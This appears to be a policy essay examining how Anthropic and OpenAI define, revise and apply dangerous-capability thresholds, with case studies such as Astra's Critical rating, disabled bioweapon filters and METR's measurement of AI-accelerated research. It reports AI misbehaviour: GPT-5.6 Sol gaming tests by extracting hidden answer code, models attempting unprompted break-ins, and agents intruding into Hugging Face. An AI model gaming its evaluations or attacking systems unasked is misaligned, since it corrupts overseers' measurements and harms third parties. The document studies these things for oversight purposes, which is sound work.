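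Anthropic writes that third parties should probably govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, it calls outside review of its reports an experiment. Its policy requires a full review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted the public version too heavily for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model is past the threshold. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review at any time.

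### Four versions of the automated-research threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more than any other. The concern is that AI systems able to do the work of AI researchers could speed up their own improvement until people no longer have time to notice and respond to new dangers.

| Version | Decisive words or test | Rate of progress used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
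| 2.2, May 2025 | Able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher"; at a higher level, two years of scaling in one | Average from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or "double the rate of progress" | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
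| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1 | The rate expected without significant help from AI, and also the fastest sustained rate seen without it |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI R&D. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do an entry-level employee's work, which a manager could recognise because most companies know what that work involves. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to strengthen security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic also set an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, and would begin testing for the full threshold once a model reached it.

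Anthropic would declare the higher threshold, AI R&D-5, crossed if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew roughly 1,000-fold in one year, or if Anthropic projected such growth. "Effective compute" combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method that achieve the same result with less. The 1,000-fold figure equals two years of growth at the average rate Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024. In that period, it estimated, computing power had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, better algorithms had contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35 a year, or roughly 1,000 (35²) over two years. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, so the threshold was less certain than it looks. If the true factor had been 2, the annual rate would have been about 24 and the threshold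 about 550.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later the company adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has no threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. The timing looks bad, although the practical loss may be small because Anthropic kept its existing security measures. The new version also has a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage, and Anthropic undertook to discuss that danger in its Risk Reports. Still, the company removed a threshold when it was struggling to confirm that its models were below it, and it didn't need outside approval to do so.

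Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy pointed out that fitting two years of progress into one could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. The second is a weaker condition because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the first meaning. A footnote gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9²).

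The same revision changed the baseline against which progress is compared. Versions 2.2 and 3.0 used a period that had already ended, while version 3.1 used the progress Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", a rate that nobody can observe once researchers are using AI every day. Version 3.1 also added another way to meet the threshold, which is that models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five. Anthropic called the update minor, though it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold in the policy's changelog.

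In July Anthropic made its threshold harder to cross. Version 3.4 adds a requirement that progress be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI began to help. Suppose that earlier rate was ninefold a year, and that progress without AI would by now have slowed to threefold, perhaps because chips are scarce, but AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, since 3² is 9, and version 3.1 could have put the company over the threshold. Under version 3.4 the company is well below it, because doubling the earlier rate means an 81-fold gain a year. The trend must also now seem likely to lead to further acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it could.

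Anthropic's reason is that if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, there is a strong argument for expecting progress to continue at the same pace. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". This is a reasonable account of the danger Anthropic has in mind, but a company whose AI supplies half of its progress arguably depends heavily on that AI and may struggle to supervise it, even if the overall pace hasn't changed. Outsiders also have little way to tell whether a developer is honestly clarifying a threshold or changing it for convenience, because either would look like a more careful definition with a sensible explanation.

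### Twofold and fivefold

OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement seems much more demanding. A model reaches it by producing a full generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and by sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also qualify.

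If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in Anthropic's illustration, a doubled rate (Anthropic's threshold) gives an 81-fold gain and a fivefold rate (OpenAI's) gives 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The gap is probably narrower in practice because the companies use different baselines. OpenAI always compares with 2024. If progress had already become twice as fast as in 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI, a further 2.5-fold speed-up would reach OpenAI's threshold, while Anthropic's would require the new, faster rate to double. OpenAI also counts model generations, while Anthropic refers to aggregate capabilities, and neither unit has a standard measure.

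OpenAI calls its fivefold test a lagging indicator, meaning it confirms the acceleration after the fact. If "several months" means three, the company would have made 15 months' worth of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, before the test was met. Anthropic can declare its threshold crossed when it expects the acceleration, which would allow an earlier response. OpenAI's early warning is its High level, which a model reaches when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. High requires only stronger security controls.

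Anthropic would probably declare its threshold crossed first, because OpenAI's is higher, but OpenAI has promised to do more once it declares. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also had a firm requirement at AI R&D-5, which was, at a minimum, security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model. Version 3.4 lists similar security among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's own plan for the threshold includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and Risk Reports with outside review.

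### What happens if a rival goes ahead

Safeguards are expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A competitor that skips such measures saves money and time. If its model is equally dangerous, the careful company's safeguards protect the public less.

OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to reduce its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done and judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the reduction, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

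Under these conditions, OpenAI could not weaken its safeguards secretly, but it might still be able to weaken them a great deal. Once a rival's unprotected model is on the market, anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from that model, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that weakening its own safeguards adds little risk. It could also easily stay more protective than a company with almost no safeguards. OpenAI's minimum safeguards would therefore depend on the least careful developer, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions held.

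Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar exception in a footnote. If a rival had crossed a threshold or was on track to do so imminently, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The main text was much firmer. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training of models at least as capable until its security met the requirement. It would withdraw a released model if temporary measures could not make it safe enough, and delete weights it could not protect.

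Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy. The earlier policy had promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argued that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

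Version 3.4 contains two promises to delay, both limited to models past the automated-research threshold. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

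Neither promise binds Anthropic if even one rival with poor safeguards is level with it. Anthropic says that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. A model that crosses only a weapons threshold triggers neither promise, although Anthropic does commit to keeping or improving its existing protections against weapons misuse.

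Anthropic's argument has some force, since a pause by one company among several might achieve little. But the commitment then lapses when competition is most intense, which is when a company is most tempted to go ahead. Any developer can reason the same way about the others, and if all of them do, no threshold stops anyone. Both companies have concluded that the remedy is industry-wide rules. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders called for shared thresholds in late 2026.

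### Who can change the text

A company that can amend its own thresholds can loosen them without invoking an exception for rivals. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two executives decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate, so they can propose a new threshold and then judge a model against it. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.4 of its policy lets it publish them the same day.

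Some amendments have followed a company's failure to comply with its own policy. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It also admitted that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the required sixfold early-warning buffer. The new policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic explained that short deadlines had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet estimate such a buffer with confidence. Both explanations are believable, and the public knows about the lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them. But Anthropic was able to change the requirements it had missed, which a bank that missed its capital requirement could not do.

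Other changes are harder to classify. Until May 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model now crosses the threshold if it can stand in for one of a small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold requires less damage but arguably more help from the model, so a given model could be closer to it or further from it than before. The April 2026 revision clearly strengthened outside scrutiny, since it also gave the trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

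OpenAI substantially revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in its decisions. It also stopped setting thresholds for persuasion, because the dangers of persuasive AI did not fit its new definition of severe harm and called for broader social remedies. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research, arguing that outsiders cannot fully study them without classified information. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. A critic who compared the two versions in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

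## What have developers done when a model neared a threshold?

Since early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported a model at or near one of their own thresholds. They usually strengthened safeguards before they were sure the model was dangerous, and sometimes delayed work. But each company chose when to announce the level and judged for itself whether its response was good enough. In one case, a required safeguard was missing for eleven months before Anthropic fixed the gap.

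### Acting on a danger that nobody has confirmed

In February 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when members of its safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that people might use the model to make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the launch so the team could run more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it with its ordinary safeguards. This account comes from Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei called the delay painful. Customers had no way to know that a worrying test had held up the release.

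In tests of Claude Opus 4 that May, Anthropic's evaluators found that the model might be able to help novices make biological weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, that doubt was enough to require stronger protections against misuse and theft, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3.

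OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the model as High in biology and switched on the safeguards for that level, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month earlier, it had described the safeguards, expert advice and extra testing it was preparing because its models were approaching the High level.

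Google's framework has an "alert threshold" below each level of dangerous capability, as an early warning. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the dangerous level. Google responded by speeding up its work on protections, and it kept the model on sale.

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted when they could not rule out that a model was dangerous. This makes sense when a missed danger would cost much more than a false alarm. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $10 billion of harm on average. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 per cent ($100 million divided by $10 billion), so a company that waited until it was fairly sure would act far too late. But a company pays for all the safeguards and may suffer only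 a small part of the harm. If it expected to bear $500 million of the $10 billion, safeguards would pay for themselves only above a 20 per cent chance of danger, and adding them at a lower probability would protect other people at the company's expense.

A weakness of the rule is that somebody still has to decide what counts as ruling out a danger. Anthropic announced that it had "ruled out" the need for ASL-4, the next level up, for Opus 4. Its first policy, in September 2023, had promised to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3, including the "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model was getting close. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out contained no such evaluations. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision of October 2024. The company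 also said, correctly, that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but it defined them only in words. Readers could see that Anthropic had ruled out ASL-4 but couldn't check its reasons against tests it had named beforehand.

Anthropic had already changed its policy, so it had not broken it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity about the 2026 rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, although it was easy to get the impression that they amounted to "binding ourselves to the mast".

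### Filters that were off for eleven months

One of the ASL-3 safeguards was a set of classifiers, automated filters that block a conversation if it seems to help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic released its first models with these classifiers in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not check conversations on the platforms where contractors talk to the company's models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

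The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so suspicious conversations never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even a would-be attacker with basic technical skills. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors as a red-teamer, someone who tries to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix the problem.

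The alert system worked up to the declaration. Anthropic noticed the danger, declared the level and announced the safeguards, but one safeguard, the classifiers, was missing on a large channel from the start. Outsiders could not have discovered this by reading the policy or by testing the public product, where the classifiers were running.

Anthropic then used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people sent during the affected period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations involved knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk,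 partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly reassuring, but red-teaming was the job where Anthropic thought an attacker could have hidden. If three of those 378 conversations had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78 per cent of the time. Even reading all 378 might not have shown whether any were malicious, since red-teamers ask for dangerous material as part of their work.

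In August 2026 Anthropic also revised a rating from its first Risk Report, published that February. The report had called the risk its models posed in this area "very low", and Anthropic now said the rating should have been "low". At the time of the first report, the classifiers were still off for contractors, and Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the change as "a quiet retroactive downgrade". Similarly, the indicator at the Davis-Besse reactor stayed green while damage grew where the indicator could not detect it.

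Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get access to models unrelated to their work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. It had no obvious reason to publicise either failure, and says it did so partly to make other developers check for the same gaps. It also wrote that finding the first failure made it more likely that there were similar ones it didn't know about.

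### Astra reaches "Critical"

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. While the company was still dealing with the consequences, a few days of internal tests on Astra, an unreleased model, produced much higher cybersecurity results than OpenAI had seen before. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

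OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It began monitoring all uses in which Astra could act through software tools, including training and tests. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI continued testing for more than three weeks before doing so.

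The table sets what OpenAI did against the framework it had published in April 2025.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new controls | A halt and Critical safeguards once a model reaches Critical, which OpenAI had not yet decided |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold | The same |
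| 28 August | Restarted the largest run under new security rules | The same |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | A halt to development until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards, and safeguards during development as well as before release |
| 3 September | Began the release, with advanced cybersecurity functions restricted | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, in OpenAI's judgement |

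OpenAI did much of what the framework requires at Critical before it declared that level. It announced its suspicion about the unreleased model the day after forming it, which was about as early as it could have. But the prescribed halt never happened as a separate step. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra through August under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days before the declaration. When it announced the rating on 1 September, it could also describe its Critical safeguards, so it had no remaining reason to halt.

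This sequence may reflect unusual care, or OpenAI may have waited until declaring the level required no further action. Both may be partly true. The framework sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical after the first worrying result, so a company can finish preparing its response before it announces the level.

The most disruptive pause, a two-week halt to some of OpenAI's frontier training, was a response to the Hugging Face break-in rather than to the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. But OpenAI's later account says it stopped the training after the break-in to secure the computers on which it trains models. The measures it clearly added because of the Astra result were the suspension of non-compliant Astra work and wider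 monitoring. OpenAI might have delayed much less if it had seen only a test score and no break-in.

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong but did not quite match the threshold's wording, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer itself, and combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it.

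OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, but it declared Critical anyway. In this case, it interpreted the threshold against its own short-term interest. Outsiders could also check part of the claim, since OpenAI was reporting the two V8 flaws to the software's maintainers.

Outsiders had much less information for judging OpenAI's claim that its safeguards were sufficient. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI also has other safeguards, including filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, but it had not published a figure beforehand for how many attacks its safeguards should stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had made a similar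 complaint in 2025 about the lower High level, saying it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack without being asked. It took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face break-in and added shortcuts that required breaking into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. However, a model might behave better in an exercise modelled on a famous incident than in an unfamiliar situation.

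At release, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Ordinary customers got a more restricted product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the agents that broke in were running on models OpenAI had not rated Critical. A real intrusion into another company is the sort of event the threshold is meant to prevent, and OpenAI had not publicly warned of it through its ratings. The break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI rated those models too low, however, since Hugging Face may not have been a "hardened" target in the framework's sense.

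### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

Working attacks demonstrated Astra's abilities. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress inside the company, which is much harder to see.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that Claude had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements because the models were already scoring near the top. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of whether AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. METR, a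 non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated R&D.

In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development and collaborates with staff on about 90 per cent of their work (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Anthropic estimated in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. That lower bound is below a doubling but does not rule one out. The documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a factor of 1.7.

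On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

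Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She works at METR but did not present herself as one of the investigators. Her reading is plausible, but the published numbers do not establish it. Anthropic's policy compares the current rate with what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and METR attributes only about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

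Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 1.9. AI accounts for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so the rate without AI would be about 1.18. AI has then multiplied progress by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.1, just over the twofold threshold. The policy also requires progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI began to help, and METR cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, Anthropic removed from the public report some evidence that METR had seen, and part of it may support Cotra's view.

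Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public therefore had an outside estimate close to a doubling before Anthropic said what that estimate meant for the threshold.

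Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and described the same acceleration to investors as an advantage. In an amended filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it said that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. It believed that using Claude to build the next Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development" and strengthening its lead (quoted by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). The company also warned in the filing that AI-assisted development could pose a considerable safety risk, and named the Responsible Scaling Policy as the means of managing it. A company in this position has reason to tell investors that the feedback loop is strong and regulators that it is still below the threshold. Both statements can be true, but they favour opposite readings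 of the evidence.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. It would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, and it had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the delay had already let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

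These measures are substantial, and they address the danger behind the threshold, which is that AI might improve itself faster than people can supervise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as first steps towards following the AI legislation it proposes. Amodei did not present them as what the policy requires once a model crosses the threshold. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic had acted "proactively".

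Anthropic's policy doesn't require a wait before the company uses a new model to build the next one, so Anthropic chose the length of its own pause. Amodei had recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted 14, although he said it might lengthen the period. Under an alert system, someone could have compared the 14 days with a response published before the company knew what it would have to give up.

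### Restraint at the company's discretion

Some of these decisions clearly had drawbacks for the companies. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei, replying to a critic, listed the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model and its very strict biology filters among the company's expensive choices. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. A "Critical" rating does advertise a model's power, and investors may value a reputation for caution. Anthropic's shares were up about 10 per cent on the day it announced the pretraining delay, though they had been volatile since the company's stock-market debut.

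Even so, these declarations are better evidence of good faith than a run of harmless results would be. Chinese cities and banks gave their least reliable readings when reporting honestly would have hurt them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes announced results that went against their interests. But the public mostly hears about the levels that companies declare. If a company tests a model, decides that a worrying result was a false alarm and releases the model, outsiders may never learn of the decision. The week of extra tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, became public through a journalist.

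In his post on the August report, thezvi says he now takes the companies' thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects a company to change a threshold, or find a reason to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects a company to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed the threshold, even if it is technically below it. Astra fits the second prediction fairly well, since OpenAI tightened its controls before deciding on the rating.

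In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from whether a model could significantly help attackers to whether it could stand in for scarce experts. In August the company reported that its models may give significant help to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web. The models would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold, which also required the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. But Anthropic's earlier rule would have required the company to show that the models were far enough below the old threshold. After two changes to its policy, the company no longer had to show this.

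Thezvi accepts that companies should sometimes loosen a threshold, because otherwise they would never dare set a strict one. But he wants them to need much stronger reasons when a model is already close to crossing it, and to accept some real disadvantages even when they have come to think the rule is mistaken. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs anyone outside its own governance to agree that its reasons are strong enough.

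## How precisely can a dangerous capability be measured?

Even an honest developer can mismeasure a dangerous capability in four ways. The test uses only a sample of the possible tasks, and a different sample would give a different score. The testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do. The test may be a poor proxy for the danger. Or it may be too easy, so that a strong model and a much stronger one both score near the top.

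More testing reduces the sampling error but does little about the other three. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes the reliability of a safety level (whether different evaluators would assign the same one) from its validity (whether it reflects the actual risk). A test can be reliable without being valid, as at Davis-Besse, where the leakage indicator was accurate but measured the wrong thing.

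### How METR arrives at a time horizon

The time horizon is probably the best-documented measure of general AI ability, and it comes as a number of hours, which makes it look precise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times to get the length of each task. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. The usual form of such a curve is

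p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

Running each task six times adds limited precision because a model often gets the same result every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A seventh run on a task that the model always fails adds no information. The number of different tasks matters more, and in a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted only about 230, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. The choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions.

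Time horizon estimates become less certain when there are too few tasks long enough to test a model's limits. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It did not believe the top of that range but said it had too few long tasks to rule it out. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, METR could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

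The measured horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. If a model fails a few very easy tasks, the curve becomes shallower, which raises the 50 per cent horizon and lowers the 80 per cent one. METR found that reasonable alternative curves would cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and could double the 80 per cent horizons. A 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours could therefore become 10.4 hours with the same test results.

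Estimates also change when the set of tasks changes. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks and different software for running the tests. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the estimate for the same Opus 4.5 model rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

### Elicitation, and a model that cheats

Before METR runs the main test, it tries the model on a small practice set. It chooses the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards it checks whether the model's text budget was large enough. A mistake at any of these points makes the model look weaker than it is. Repeating the test in the same way doesn't correct this elicitation shortfall, because it always lowers the score. Sampling errors can raise or lower the score, so they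 partly cancel out when a tester repeats the test with new tasks.

METR's (2026) June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how these errors interact. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules for scoring these attempts.

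| How METR scored a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule for scoring the attempts in which Sol cheated has a different fault. Counting them all as failures may understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and makes the interval so wide that it is almost useless. If they count as successes, the test partly measures how well the model exploits flaws in tests, which is a worrying skill but a different one from doing 270 hours of software work.

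METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That conclusion seems sensible, but METR based it on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress, not on the time horizon.

### When the test is a poor stand-in

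METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. Most real work has neither property. METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

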